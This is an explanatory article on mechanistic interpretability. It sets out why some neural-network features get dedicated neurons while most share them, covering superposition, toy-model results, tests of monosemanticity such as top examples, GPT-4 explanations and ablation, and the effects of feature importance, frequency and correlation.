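# Why some features get dedicated neurons while most share them

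## What does it mean for a feature to have its own neuron?

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers, and its hidden layers are made up of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes on a single number, its activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, often start by checking which inputs raise a given neuron's activation. A minority of neurons respond to one kind of input, such as French text or a curve at a certain angle in an image. Most neurons, at least in language models, respond to several unrelated things. Researchers have proposed at least five explanations for why the minority exists, but the question is still open.

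### Two neurons from one model

Dedicated and shared neurons turn up in the same network. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, one of which is active on French text and nearly inactive on other text. The researchers held this neuron at zero on every token (a word or word fragment that the model reads) and measured the loss, the model's prediction error. Loss on French text rose by 8% on average, a large effect for one neuron in 12,000, while loss on other text hardly changed.

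By contrast, a neuron in the second layer of the same model responds to pieces of text with no known feature in common. It fires on "factors" after "prime", on "Coven" after "International", and on the fragment "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe".

The second kind is easy to find elsewhere. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in the vision model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For a rough idea of the proportions, the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance in activation for only 5,203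 neurons, or 1.7%. That figure probably undercounts the neurons that respond to a single feature, since GPT-4 could have missed features that are hard to put into words.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) asks why neurons line up with recognisable properties in some cases but not others, and why some models have many such neurons while others have hardly any. Networks don't always store one property per neuron, because the "prime factors" neuron would not exist if they did. They also don't scatter properties over neurons with no regard for which neuron is which, because the French neuron would then be a remarkable accident. An explanation has to account for both kinds of neuron, often inside one model.

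### How an MLP neuron works

Pythia is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. For each token, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons and work on each token's vector separately.

An MLP neuron has three learned parts: a vector of input weights *w*, a number *b* called the bias, and a vector of output weights *v*. It computes its output in four steps.

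1. It takes the dot product of *w* with *x*, a normalised copy of the residual stream. The result is large when *x* points in a direction similar to *w*.
2. It adds *b*. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the dot product has to clear.
3. It applies the activation function σ, which gives the activation *a* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*). A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Pythia uses GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU.
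4. It adds *a* times *v* to the residual stream.

Suppose a French neuron has a bias of −2. On a French token the dot product might be 3.2, so the activation under ReLU is 1.2 and the neuron adds 1.2*v* to the stream. On an English token the dot product might be 0.4. Adding the bias gives −1.6, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron adds nothing.

Step 3 happens to each neuron separately, so the neuron axes differ from every other direction in the layer's activation space. Interpretability researchers say such a layer has a privileged basis, and this is why it makes sense to ask about individual neurons.

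After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities of coming next. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding therefore shows which tokens the neuron directly promotes or suppresses. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on sentence-ending punctuation, and found that these neurons raise the logits of most capitalised tokens and lower those of most lowercase ones. The calculation leaves out any effect a neuron has through later layers, which also take its output as input.

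Some neurons' output weights also look specific to one concept. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) discusses "concept vectors", MLP neurons whose output weights strongly promote tokens belonging to one concept. Earlier researchers found them in the open models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, and removing them damages the model's ability to produce knowledge about that concept.

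### Features, and what counts as one

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "there is a curve here". A monosemantic neuron, also commonly called "clean" or "dedicated", responds to exactly one feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage and colleagues consider three versions. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat" does. It could be any property that humans find understandable, but that would exclude properties a network has learned and people don't yet understand. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular, which matters here because it means every feature has its own neuron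 in some network. The question is then why a feature has its own neuron in a network of a particular size.

The word "unrelated" is also imprecise, because whether a neuron's triggers are related depends on how the features are defined. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to both cats and dogs is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" if its triggers share a meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, and "polysemantic" if it responds to a mixture like dice and poetry. They admit that the distinction is subjective.

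How much of the reported polysemanticity is real depends partly on where that line is drawn. Cammarata (2026) argues that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns, a proposal that motivates *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, which is evidence that neurons are useful units. But it is only weak evidence that each neuron has a single meaning, because a neuron can do a definite job in one circuit and other jobs elsewhere.

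### Superposition and interference

Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space. The network represents the active features as the sum of their direction vectors, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is active. A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of this sum with the feature's direction.

If all the feature directions are perpendicular, each feature can be read exactly. But a space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model can use far more features than it has neurons. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Some directions must then overlap, and the error one feature causes in reading another is called interference.

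In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) represent three colour features as vectors in two dimensions, with red at (1, 0), green at (−1/2, √3/2) and blue at (−1/2, −√3/2). Each vector has length 1, and each pair is 120 degrees apart, which is as far as three directions in a plane can spread. The dot product of any two is therefore the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5.

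| Features active at strength 1 | Stored point | Reading for red | Reading for green | Reading for blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Red, green and blue | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only red is active, the readings for green and blue should be 0 but are −0.5. Applying a ReLU after the reading corrects this, because it turns both negative numbers into zero and leaves red's reading of 1 unchanged. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this works for any non-negative strength, as long as only one feature is active. With red and green both active, ReLU still removes the false reading for blue, but red and green are each read at half strength. With all three equally active, the stored point is the same as when none are active, so no method of reading can distinguish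 the two cases.

Superposition works well when features are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs, because sparse features rarely occur together. For example, two independent features that are each present on 1% of inputs occur together on 0.01% of them.

Superposition guarantees that some neurons are polysemantic, but not that all of them are. If a layer with 100 neurons represents 1,000 features and spreads them evenly, each neuron carries 10. The network could instead give 10 features their own neurons and pack the other 990 into the remaining 90 neurons, at 11 per neuron. Those 10 features would then have no interference, and the rest would be only slightly more crowded. The counting argument doesn't determine which features should get their own neurons, or whether any should.

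### Three claims that people run together

"This feature has its own neuron" can mean three things:

- The feature has its own dimension: its direction is perpendicular to the direction of every other feature.
- The feature's direction is a neuron: it lies along one neuron's axis and involves no other neuron.
- The neuron carries nothing else: no other feature moves its activation.

A feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. Shi and colleagues start with two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the two feature directions by 45 degrees. At strength 1, one feature now gives the two neurons the values 0.71 and 0.71, and the other gives −0.71 and 0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so each looks polysemantic. But the directions are still perpendicular, so each feature can still be read exactly and there is no superposition. A polysemantic neuron on its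 own therefore does not prove superposition. Gurnee and colleagues stress that showing superposition requires counting features across the layer and finding more of them than neurons.

They also describe a feature that sits on exactly one neuron but shares it with another feature. Imagine 100 neurons, each of which represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The two features on each neuron share a single dimension, but text is almost never both Python and romance, so later layers can use the context to determine which one applies.

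Two neurons can also represent the same feature. Suppose both fire on French text and nothing else. Each is monosemantic, and French has a dimension of its own, but that dimension runs diagonally between the two neurons' axes. Zeroing one neuron would remove only part of the feature.

The first two claims together entail the third in exact geometry, because if French lies along one neuron's axis and every other feature is perpendicular to it, no other feature can change that neuron's activation. In a real model, nobody has the full list of features. Researchers can show that a neuron separates French from the other languages they tested, but the neuron may still respond to something rare that they never tried.

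A neuron axis can also be special to the network (privileged) without representing only one feature (monosemantic). *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) makes this distinction and finds that independently trained language models have similar patterns of tuning along individual coordinates of the residual stream, even though no activation function acts on those coordinates one by one.

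### The candidate explanations

Each of the five proposals picks out a different property of the feature, or of the training run, as the thing that earns a neuron:

- Importance: if representing a feature badly would raise the loss a great deal, keeping it free of interference may be worth a whole neuron, which is what Gurnee and colleagues suggest for features like "this text is French".
- Frequency: a feature that is active on many inputs would often collide with anything that shared its direction.
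- The need for a nonlinear gate: some features may need an activation function applied to them alone, and in an MLP layer only a separate neuron can provide that.
- A direct role in the output: a neuron that raises or lowers the logits of one set of tokens may be clean because that set forms a single job, and Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found neurons of this type among the 1–5% that recur when GPT-2 models train from different random seeds.
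- Chance in training: the random starting weights, and the path that training takes from them, may leave one feature alone on a neuron and put two others together for no reason to do with the features themselves.

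## How can we tell that a neuron is dedicated to one feature?

To test these explanations, researchers first need to know which neurons are dedicated. Gurnee and colleagues, who found the French neuron, concede that conclusive statements about monosemanticity are not yet possible. Researchers have only partial tests, and the share of neurons that pass depends heavily on which test they use.

### Top-activating examples

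The quickest test is to run the model on a lot of text and read the ten or twenty excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. If they all have something in common, the neuron seems to represent it.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how this can go wrong. They ran BERT, an older language model from Google, on four collections of sentences. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels had characters taking things out of briefcases and pockets. Each list on its own looked like good evidence that the neuron had a single meaning.

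Other neurons also showed different patterns in different collections, with an average of 2.5 patterns across the four collections for 25 randomly chosen neurons. When pairs of annotators read these neurons' top-ten lists, both found a shared pattern 80% of the time. Both also found a pattern for 82% of random directions in BERT's activation space, which have no special status in the network, compared with 14% for sentences picked at random. So a clear theme in the top ten is not evidence that the neuron is special.

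Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other, and so similar.

The "neurons" here were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final sentence vector, not MLP neurons. These coordinates are not a privileged basis, so there was less reason to expect each to have its own meaning. So the result is stronger evidence against the test than against the idea that MLP neurons have their own meanings. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token are less prone to the illusion, and its top examples for such neurons came from at least two different sources of text.

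### The rest of the activation range

Top examples also leave out whatever activates a neuron more weakly. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 8 on French text and 3 on recipes. The top twenty excerpts would all be French, but later layers would receive the recipe signal too.

One remedy is to look at the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues split each collection into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Within a single collection, this held for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some neurons track something general, but most of the apparent trends were specific to one kind of text.

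### Precision and recall

If researchers have text labelled for a feature, they can measure a neuron's precision and recall instead of reading examples. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings where the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences where the neuron fires. A neuron dedicated to French should score high on both.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives a small example. A neuron is run on six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and fires on the dogs and the cat. The last column is the number of images that have the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that have the label, make the neuron fire, or both.

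| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Oikarinen and colleagues use the names "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron.)

Only "pet" gets a perfect score in both columns. Someone who reads only the top examples sees just the precision column, where "animal" scores as well as "pet". The common practice of asking people to rate a vision neuron's top images has the same problem. A broad enough label will cover anything a neuron responds to, which makes almost any neuron look dedicated to one feature.

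Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall to diagnose how a neuron fails to match its feature label. A neuron with high recall but low precision is polysemantic or represents something more general than the label. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French.

The answer also depends on what the labelled feature is compared with. In a dataset of politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people in general would look like a politician neuron, because few random words refer to people. Labelling is also a poor way to survey a whole model, because somebody has to think of each feature first.

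### Explanations written and scored by GPT-4

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the survey. This OpenAI project is the source of the 1.7% figure for GPT-2 above. It handled each neuron in three steps:

1. GPT-4 read excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation on each token, and wrote a short explanation.
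2. GPT-4 then received only the explanation and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations, so a perfect explanation scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

The project covered all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. The average score was only about 0.15. OpenAI's summary of the work reports over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which is well under 1% of the total, and adds that most of these were not very interesting. (A correlation of 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variance, so this is a stricter bar than the one behind the 1.7%.)

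A low score doesn't show that a neuron is polysemantic. Scores rose when the researchers used more capable models to write the explanations, so at least some of the low scores were due to poor explanations.

High scores were unreliable too. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of the neurons that scored at least 0.8. For each one, they generated sentences containing words that fit the explanation, and searched a large body of text for other words that made the neuron fire. The neurons fired on only 64% of the words that fit. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" failed to fire on "Thursday" in a test sentence. The explanations also covered only half of the words that made the neurons fire, which is stronger evidence against dedication. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing,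 a harsh standard, and some of the stray firings may have been weak. But even within this top group, neurons with higher GPT-4 scores did no better on the new test.

The likely cause is the sample behind the original scores, each of which came from ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of exposing the mistake. A rare second meaning would go undetected in the same way if it activated the neuron too weakly to reach the top five.

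Oikarinen and colleagues confirmed the problem by taking neurons with good labels, adding random false cases to make the labels too broad, and checking whether the score fell. Correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons with ordinary random sampling, but for only about 60% when half the sample came from top activations.

### Automated description since then

Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They generated 25 candidate descriptions at a time and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations, which cost about five cents per neuron. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's.

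These scores are much higher than 0.15, but they are not comparable because Choi and colleagues trained the model that guesses activations specifically for that job. With an ordinary model guessing, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and the human's scored 0.34, so a score depends partly on which model does the guessing. The test excerpts were also mostly top examples (20 top, 5 random), and the researchers found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

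It is harder to tell whether a neuron in Llama is dedicated to one feature, because each neuron multiplies two quantities and its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Choi and colleagues therefore had to describe positive and negative activations separately. One neuron was most positive on phrases like "east coast" and most negative on places in the Pacific Northwest, which could reasonably be counted as one feature (which coast) or two.

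More recent methods don't assume that a neuron has one meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five groups by topic, and has a language model describe each group. If the five descriptions are similar, the neuron is probably monosemantic. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic turned out to respond to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles, among other things.

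PRISM's best description for each neuron scored 0.85 at separating matching text from ordinary text, where 0.5 is chance. The explanations from Bills and colleagues scored 0.64. The comparison somewhat favors PRISM because it uses the best of five descriptions for each neuron. The best of five descriptions taken from other neurons scored 0.65.

In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried to count how many meanings each neuron has. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 per neuron in the layers they sampled from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. These counts are hard to interpret. The method breaks a written explanation of a neuron into separate conditions and groups those with similar meanings, so a wordier explanation could produce a higher count for the same neuron.

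Transcoders, which are wider, sparser replacements trained to imitate an MLP layer, provide a different kind of evidence. A transcoder can use directions that involve many neurons at once. Its features usually score as more interpretable than neurons do, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many of them are individual neurons "in disguise". If a transcoder learns a single neuron's direction when it could have learned any other, that is some reason to treat the neuron as a meaningful unit.

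### Ablation

The tests described so far measure what makes a neuron fire. But a neuron could fire only on French without the rest of the model using it. Researchers check for use with ablation, in which they overwrite the neuron's activation and measure the effect on the output. The French neuron passed this test.

The choice of replacement value matters because a neuron may rarely be zero, and setting it to zero could make the model go wrong simply by putting it in an unfamiliar state. Arora and colleagues mainly use mean ablation, which sets a neuron to its average activation over a dataset. They also test a group of neurons in two ways. The behaviour should remain when they ablate everything outside the group, and disappear when they ablate the group itself. Their subject-verb agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B came close to passing both tests perfectly once it had about 200 neurons.

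Huang and colleagues used a more demanding intervention on GPT-2 XL. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They tried this with groups of neurons chosen by GPT-4 score, which on most tasks had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept directly had much more effect, so the weak results were due at least partly to the explanations. But the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

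That doesn't contradict the result for the French neuron, because a neuron can shift the average loss without controlling any particular answer. Ablation can also miss a neuron's second function if it is rare. If that function comes up once in a million tokens, removing the neuron will barely change the average loss on other text.

### How broad is one feature?

The share of neurons that look clean depends on the test. It ranges from under 1% in GPT-2 XL, where the test is a simulation score of at least 0.8, to 80% in BERT, where the test is a visible theme in the top ten. The models and the kinds of "neuron" also differ, but much of the gap comes from what each test requires.

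Even a perfect test would not settle what counts as one feature. Suppose a neuron fires on legal text, and 20 excerpts that activate it consist of 9 contracts, 6 court judgments and 5 statutes. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) scores a unit by finding the largest group of activating cases that share one specific meaning and dividing its size by the total number of cases. The neuron scores 20/20 if "legal text" is one feature, but 9/20 if contracts, judgments and statutes are separate features. The scoring rule excludes meanings that are "overly broad", but someone still has to decide whether "legal text" is one of them.

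Some measures don't use labels, so they don't depend on how labels are worded. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) takes pairs of inputs that activate the same unit and measures how much the other units they activate overlap. If one input also activates units 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other also activates 3, 4 and 5, they share two units out of five, so the pair scores 0.4. The unit's score is the average over pairs. This score probably still depends on how broad the feature is. Two contracts are likely to have more in common than a contract and a court judgment, so a contract neuron would tend to score higher than a legal-text neuron even if both were equally dedicated.

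*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* compares the selectivity of groups of neurons as models grow, without treating monosemanticity as having a fixed definition. For language models, it measures how concentrated a neuron's direct effect on the output is, which is high if the neuron strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. This can show that one group is more selective than another without settling how many neurons are monosemantic.

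## When do importance and frequency earn a feature its own dimension?

The effects of importance and frequency are hard to test in a real language model, because nobody knows all of its features or how much each one matters. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training very small networks on artificial data. They chose the features, how often each one is active, and how much errors in it add to the loss. Their results are about dimensions rather than neurons, because the hidden layer in these networks has no activation function and so no privileged basis.

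### The toy model

Each input is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one for each feature. A feature is zero with probability *S* (the sparsity) and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* hidden dimensions, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then tries to reproduce it:

1. It computes the hidden vector *h* = *Wx*. Each column of *W* is one feature's direction.
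2. It takes the dot product of *h* with each feature's direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The output is *x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Training minimises the sum of *I*(*x* − *x′*)² over all features, which is each feature's squared error multiplied by its importance *I*. An error in a feature with importance 1 adds ten times as much to the loss as the same error in a feature with importance 0.1.

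If the network gives a feature no direction, the best it can do is always output that feature's average value, which the bias supplies. When features overlap, a slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small false readings.

Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between how much representing a feature lowers the loss and how much interference raises it. In a model without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the network represents the *m* most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. The ReLU changes this because it removes negative false readings, as in the example with three colours.

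### What happens as features become rarer

One experiment used 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before it. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15.

As the features became sparser, the network represented more of them. The extra features first appeared in antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. These pairs formed among the less important features, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions with others. A larger version with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

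The middle of this range is the most relevant to explaining clean neurons, because a single network there has both dedicated and shared dimensions, and importance determines which features get a dedicated one.

To find the boundaries, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and only one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied how often the features were active from always to 1% of the time. They trained ten networks at each setting and discarded the one with the highest loss. The resulting phase diagram has three regions. The network ignores the second feature if it is unimportant and frequent, gives it the dimension if it is important and frequent, and makes the two features share the dimension if they are sparse.

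### Two features in one dimension

This case is small enough to work out by hand. Features A and B have importances 1 and *r*, where *r* is at most 1. Each is active with probability *p*, independently of the other, and when active takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

Suppose the network gives the dimension to A. It reproduces A exactly and always outputs B's average, *p*/2, for B. The expected squared error for B is B's variance, *p*/3 − *p*²/4, so the loss is *r*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4).

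Now suppose A and B share a dimension, with a weight of +1 for A, −1 for B and no bias. The hidden value is A − B, and the two outputs are ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A). If only one feature is active, both outputs are right. If A is 0.8 and B is 0.3, the hidden value is 0.5, so the network outputs 0.5 for A and 0 for B. Both are wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value is 1/6 on average, and both features are active at once with probability *p*², so the expected loss from sharing is (1 + *r*)*p*²/6.

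Sharing is cheaper than dropping B when *p* is below 4*r*/(2 + 5*r*).

| Importance of B relative to A | Sharing is cheaper if each feature is active on less than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% of inputs |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.01 | 2% |

For rare features, dropping B adds loss roughly proportional to *p*, while sharing the dimension adds loss proportional to *p*². At *p* = 0.01 and equal importance, dropping B therefore adds about 100 times as much loss as sharing. A would have to be about 200 times as important as B to justify giving it the whole dimension. So when features are very sparse, a feature gets its own dimension only if importance is extremely uneven.

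The ReLU is essential here. Without it, A would produce a spurious negative value for B every time A was active, and the loss from sharing would be (1 + *r*)*p*/3. This is greater than the loss from dropping B, whatever the value of *p*.

These formulas compare particular arrangements, but a trained network can also use weights in between. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network with no bias. He found that the best weights can change gradually with sparsity, which explains why part of the phase diagram looks blurry. He also found a "confused feature" arrangement that occurs when both features are frequent and important. In this arrangement, A and B both have a weight of about 0.71, so the network can't distinguish them.

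The missing bias probably makes that arrangement look better than it is. With equal importance, confusing the two features gives a loss of *p*/3 − *p*²/4, the same as dropping B and using a bias to output its average. Without the bias, dropping B gives a higher loss, *p*/3, than confusing them.

### How some features keep a dimension while others share

With only one dimension, the network can dedicate it to A only by dropping B. Once there are three features and two dimensions, one feature can have its own dimension while the other two share the second, a case that Elhage and colleagues also studied. Suppose A, B and C have importances of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and each is active on 10% of inputs.

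| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| A has its own dimension; B and C share | 0.0012 |
| B has its own dimension; A and C share | 0.0020 |
| C has its own dimension; A and B share | 0.0025 |
| A and B have their own dimensions; C is absent | 0.0062 |

Any two of these features are active together on 1% of inputs, so every pair would collide equally often if it shared a dimension. Loss is therefore lowest when the two least important features share one, which leaves A with its own. If each feature were active on more than 40% of inputs, dropping C would give a lower loss than sharing.

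A's position also depends on how many other features there are. If we add a feature D with the same importance and frequency as C, A no longer gets its own dimension, although nothing about A has changed. Putting all four features into two antipodal pairs gives a loss of 0.0032, while keeping A separate, letting B and C share, and dropping D gives a loss of 0.0073. So no fixed level of importance guarantees a feature its own dimension. Whether it gets one depends on how important it is compared with the other features that could use the space, and on how many of those there are.

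### Frequency on its own

So far A and B have been equally frequent. If A is active with probability *p*₁ and B with *p*₂, the loss is (1 + *r*)*p*₁*p*₂/6 from sharing and *r*(*p*₂/3 − *p*₂²/4) from dropping B.

When B is rare, the loss from sharing the dimension and the loss from giving it to A alone are both roughly proportional to *p*₂, so B's exact frequency hardly affects which is lower. A's frequency does affect it, because sharing gives the lower loss only when *p*₁ is below about 2*r*/(1 + *r*). If B is a tenth as important as A, then A gets the dimension to itself once it is active on more than about 18% of inputs. If they are equally important and B is very rare, sharing gives the lower loss even when A is active almost all the time.

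With three features and two dimensions, frequency alone can be enough to give a feature its own dimension. Suppose A, B and C are equally important but active on 20%, 10% and 5% of inputs. A and B are active together on 2% of inputs, A and C on 1%, and B and C on 0.5%. Pairing B with C causes the least error, so A gets its own dimension because it is the most frequent.

Elhage and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in training. Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, formed a regular pentagon. When one feature became more frequent, the others moved away from it. When it became rarer, the others moved closer, and eventually the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four in two antipodal pairs.

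In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied the same model at a much larger scale, with up to 10,000 equally important features. They show that if the features are independent and rare, giving *m* features a dimension each and dropping the rest is never the best solution. Adding one more feature opposite an existing one reduces the loss by an amount proportional to *p* and increases it by an amount proportional to *p*², as in the two-feature example.

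In narrow networks, some features had no direction, even when all the features had identical statistics. Wider networks represented all of them. But the networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, so at least some features had to share dimensions.

When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones were more likely to have a direction in a narrow network. They also took up more space and had less interference, but this is a weaker result than each getting a whole dimension. The theoretical analysis behind it is accurate only when frequencies are not too uneven, and the frequencies of real features may well differ by much more than that.

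Frequency can also affect the outcome through the speed of learning. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the sparsity experiment with 20 hidden dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. With 20 features, there was room for each to have its own dimension. Yet in the first run, about 82% of them counted as shared when each was absent from 99% of inputs, because the network had not trained for long enough. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network takes longer to learn a good direction for it. Some rare features in real models might share dimensions for the same reason, rather than because sharing is the best use of the space.

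The corrected experiment also supports the point about competition. With more features per dimension, most features started sharing dimensions at lower sparsity.

### Features that tend to occur together

In all these formulas, the penalty for sharing comes only from inputs on which both features are active. If A and B are independent, both are active with probability *p*₁*p*₂, but related features may occur together much more often and incompatible ones may never occur together. The table compares three cases in which A and B are equally important and each is active on 10% of inputs. "Same direction" means both have a weight of 0.71, as in McGrath's confused arrangement.

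| How A and B occur | Opposite directions | Same direction | A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Independently | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Always together | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

If A and B never occur together, they can share a dimension without adding any error. A neuron that represents both Python code and romance novels comes close to this case. If they always occur together, putting them in opposite directions produces slightly more error than dropping B. Giving them the same direction then produces the least error, because it preserves roughly their total strength and loses only the difference between them.

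This matches what Elhage and colleagues found when they trained networks on sets of correlated and anticorrelated features. Features in a correlated set, which were always active or inactive together, got perpendicular directions if there was room and similar directions if there wasn't. With even less room, they merged into one direction, their principal component (the combination that captures most of their variation). Features in an anticorrelated set, only one of which could be active at a time, tended to get opposite directions.

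In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were almost perpendicular, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. So a feature without its own dimension can still get almost no interference from the features it usually occurs with, because it overlaps mostly with features that are rarely active at the same time.

Real text has more complicated correlations. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same design to compress lists of the words that appear in Wikipedia passages, using a 10,000-word vocabulary. The overlap between features was often useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear in the same passages, so if their directions overlap, the presence of "December" helps the network reproduce "Christmas".

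With 200 hidden dimensions, related words formed clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions. A smaller experiment used 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like the months of the year. With fewer than 6 dimensions the features were arranged in a circle, with 6 to 10 they formed antipodal pairs, and with 12 each had its own dimension.

A collision between related features can reduce the error, which weakens the argument that frequent features need their own dimensions to avoid collisions. Such collisions also make it harder to tell whether a direction represents one feature. If "December" and "Christmas" share a direction, a researcher could reasonably label it as a single feature for the winter holidays.

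### Weak and strong superposition

How a model is trained also affects whether its features share dimensions. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used almost the same model with 1,000 features (10,240 in the larger runs) and made some features much more frequent than others. They varied weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They also tried negative values, which pushed each feature's vector towards a length of 1.

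With enough positive weight decay, the networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. In the ideal case, each of the most frequent features has its own dimension and the rest have no direction. With negative weight decay, the networks were in strong superposition, where every feature has a direction and the directions overlap.

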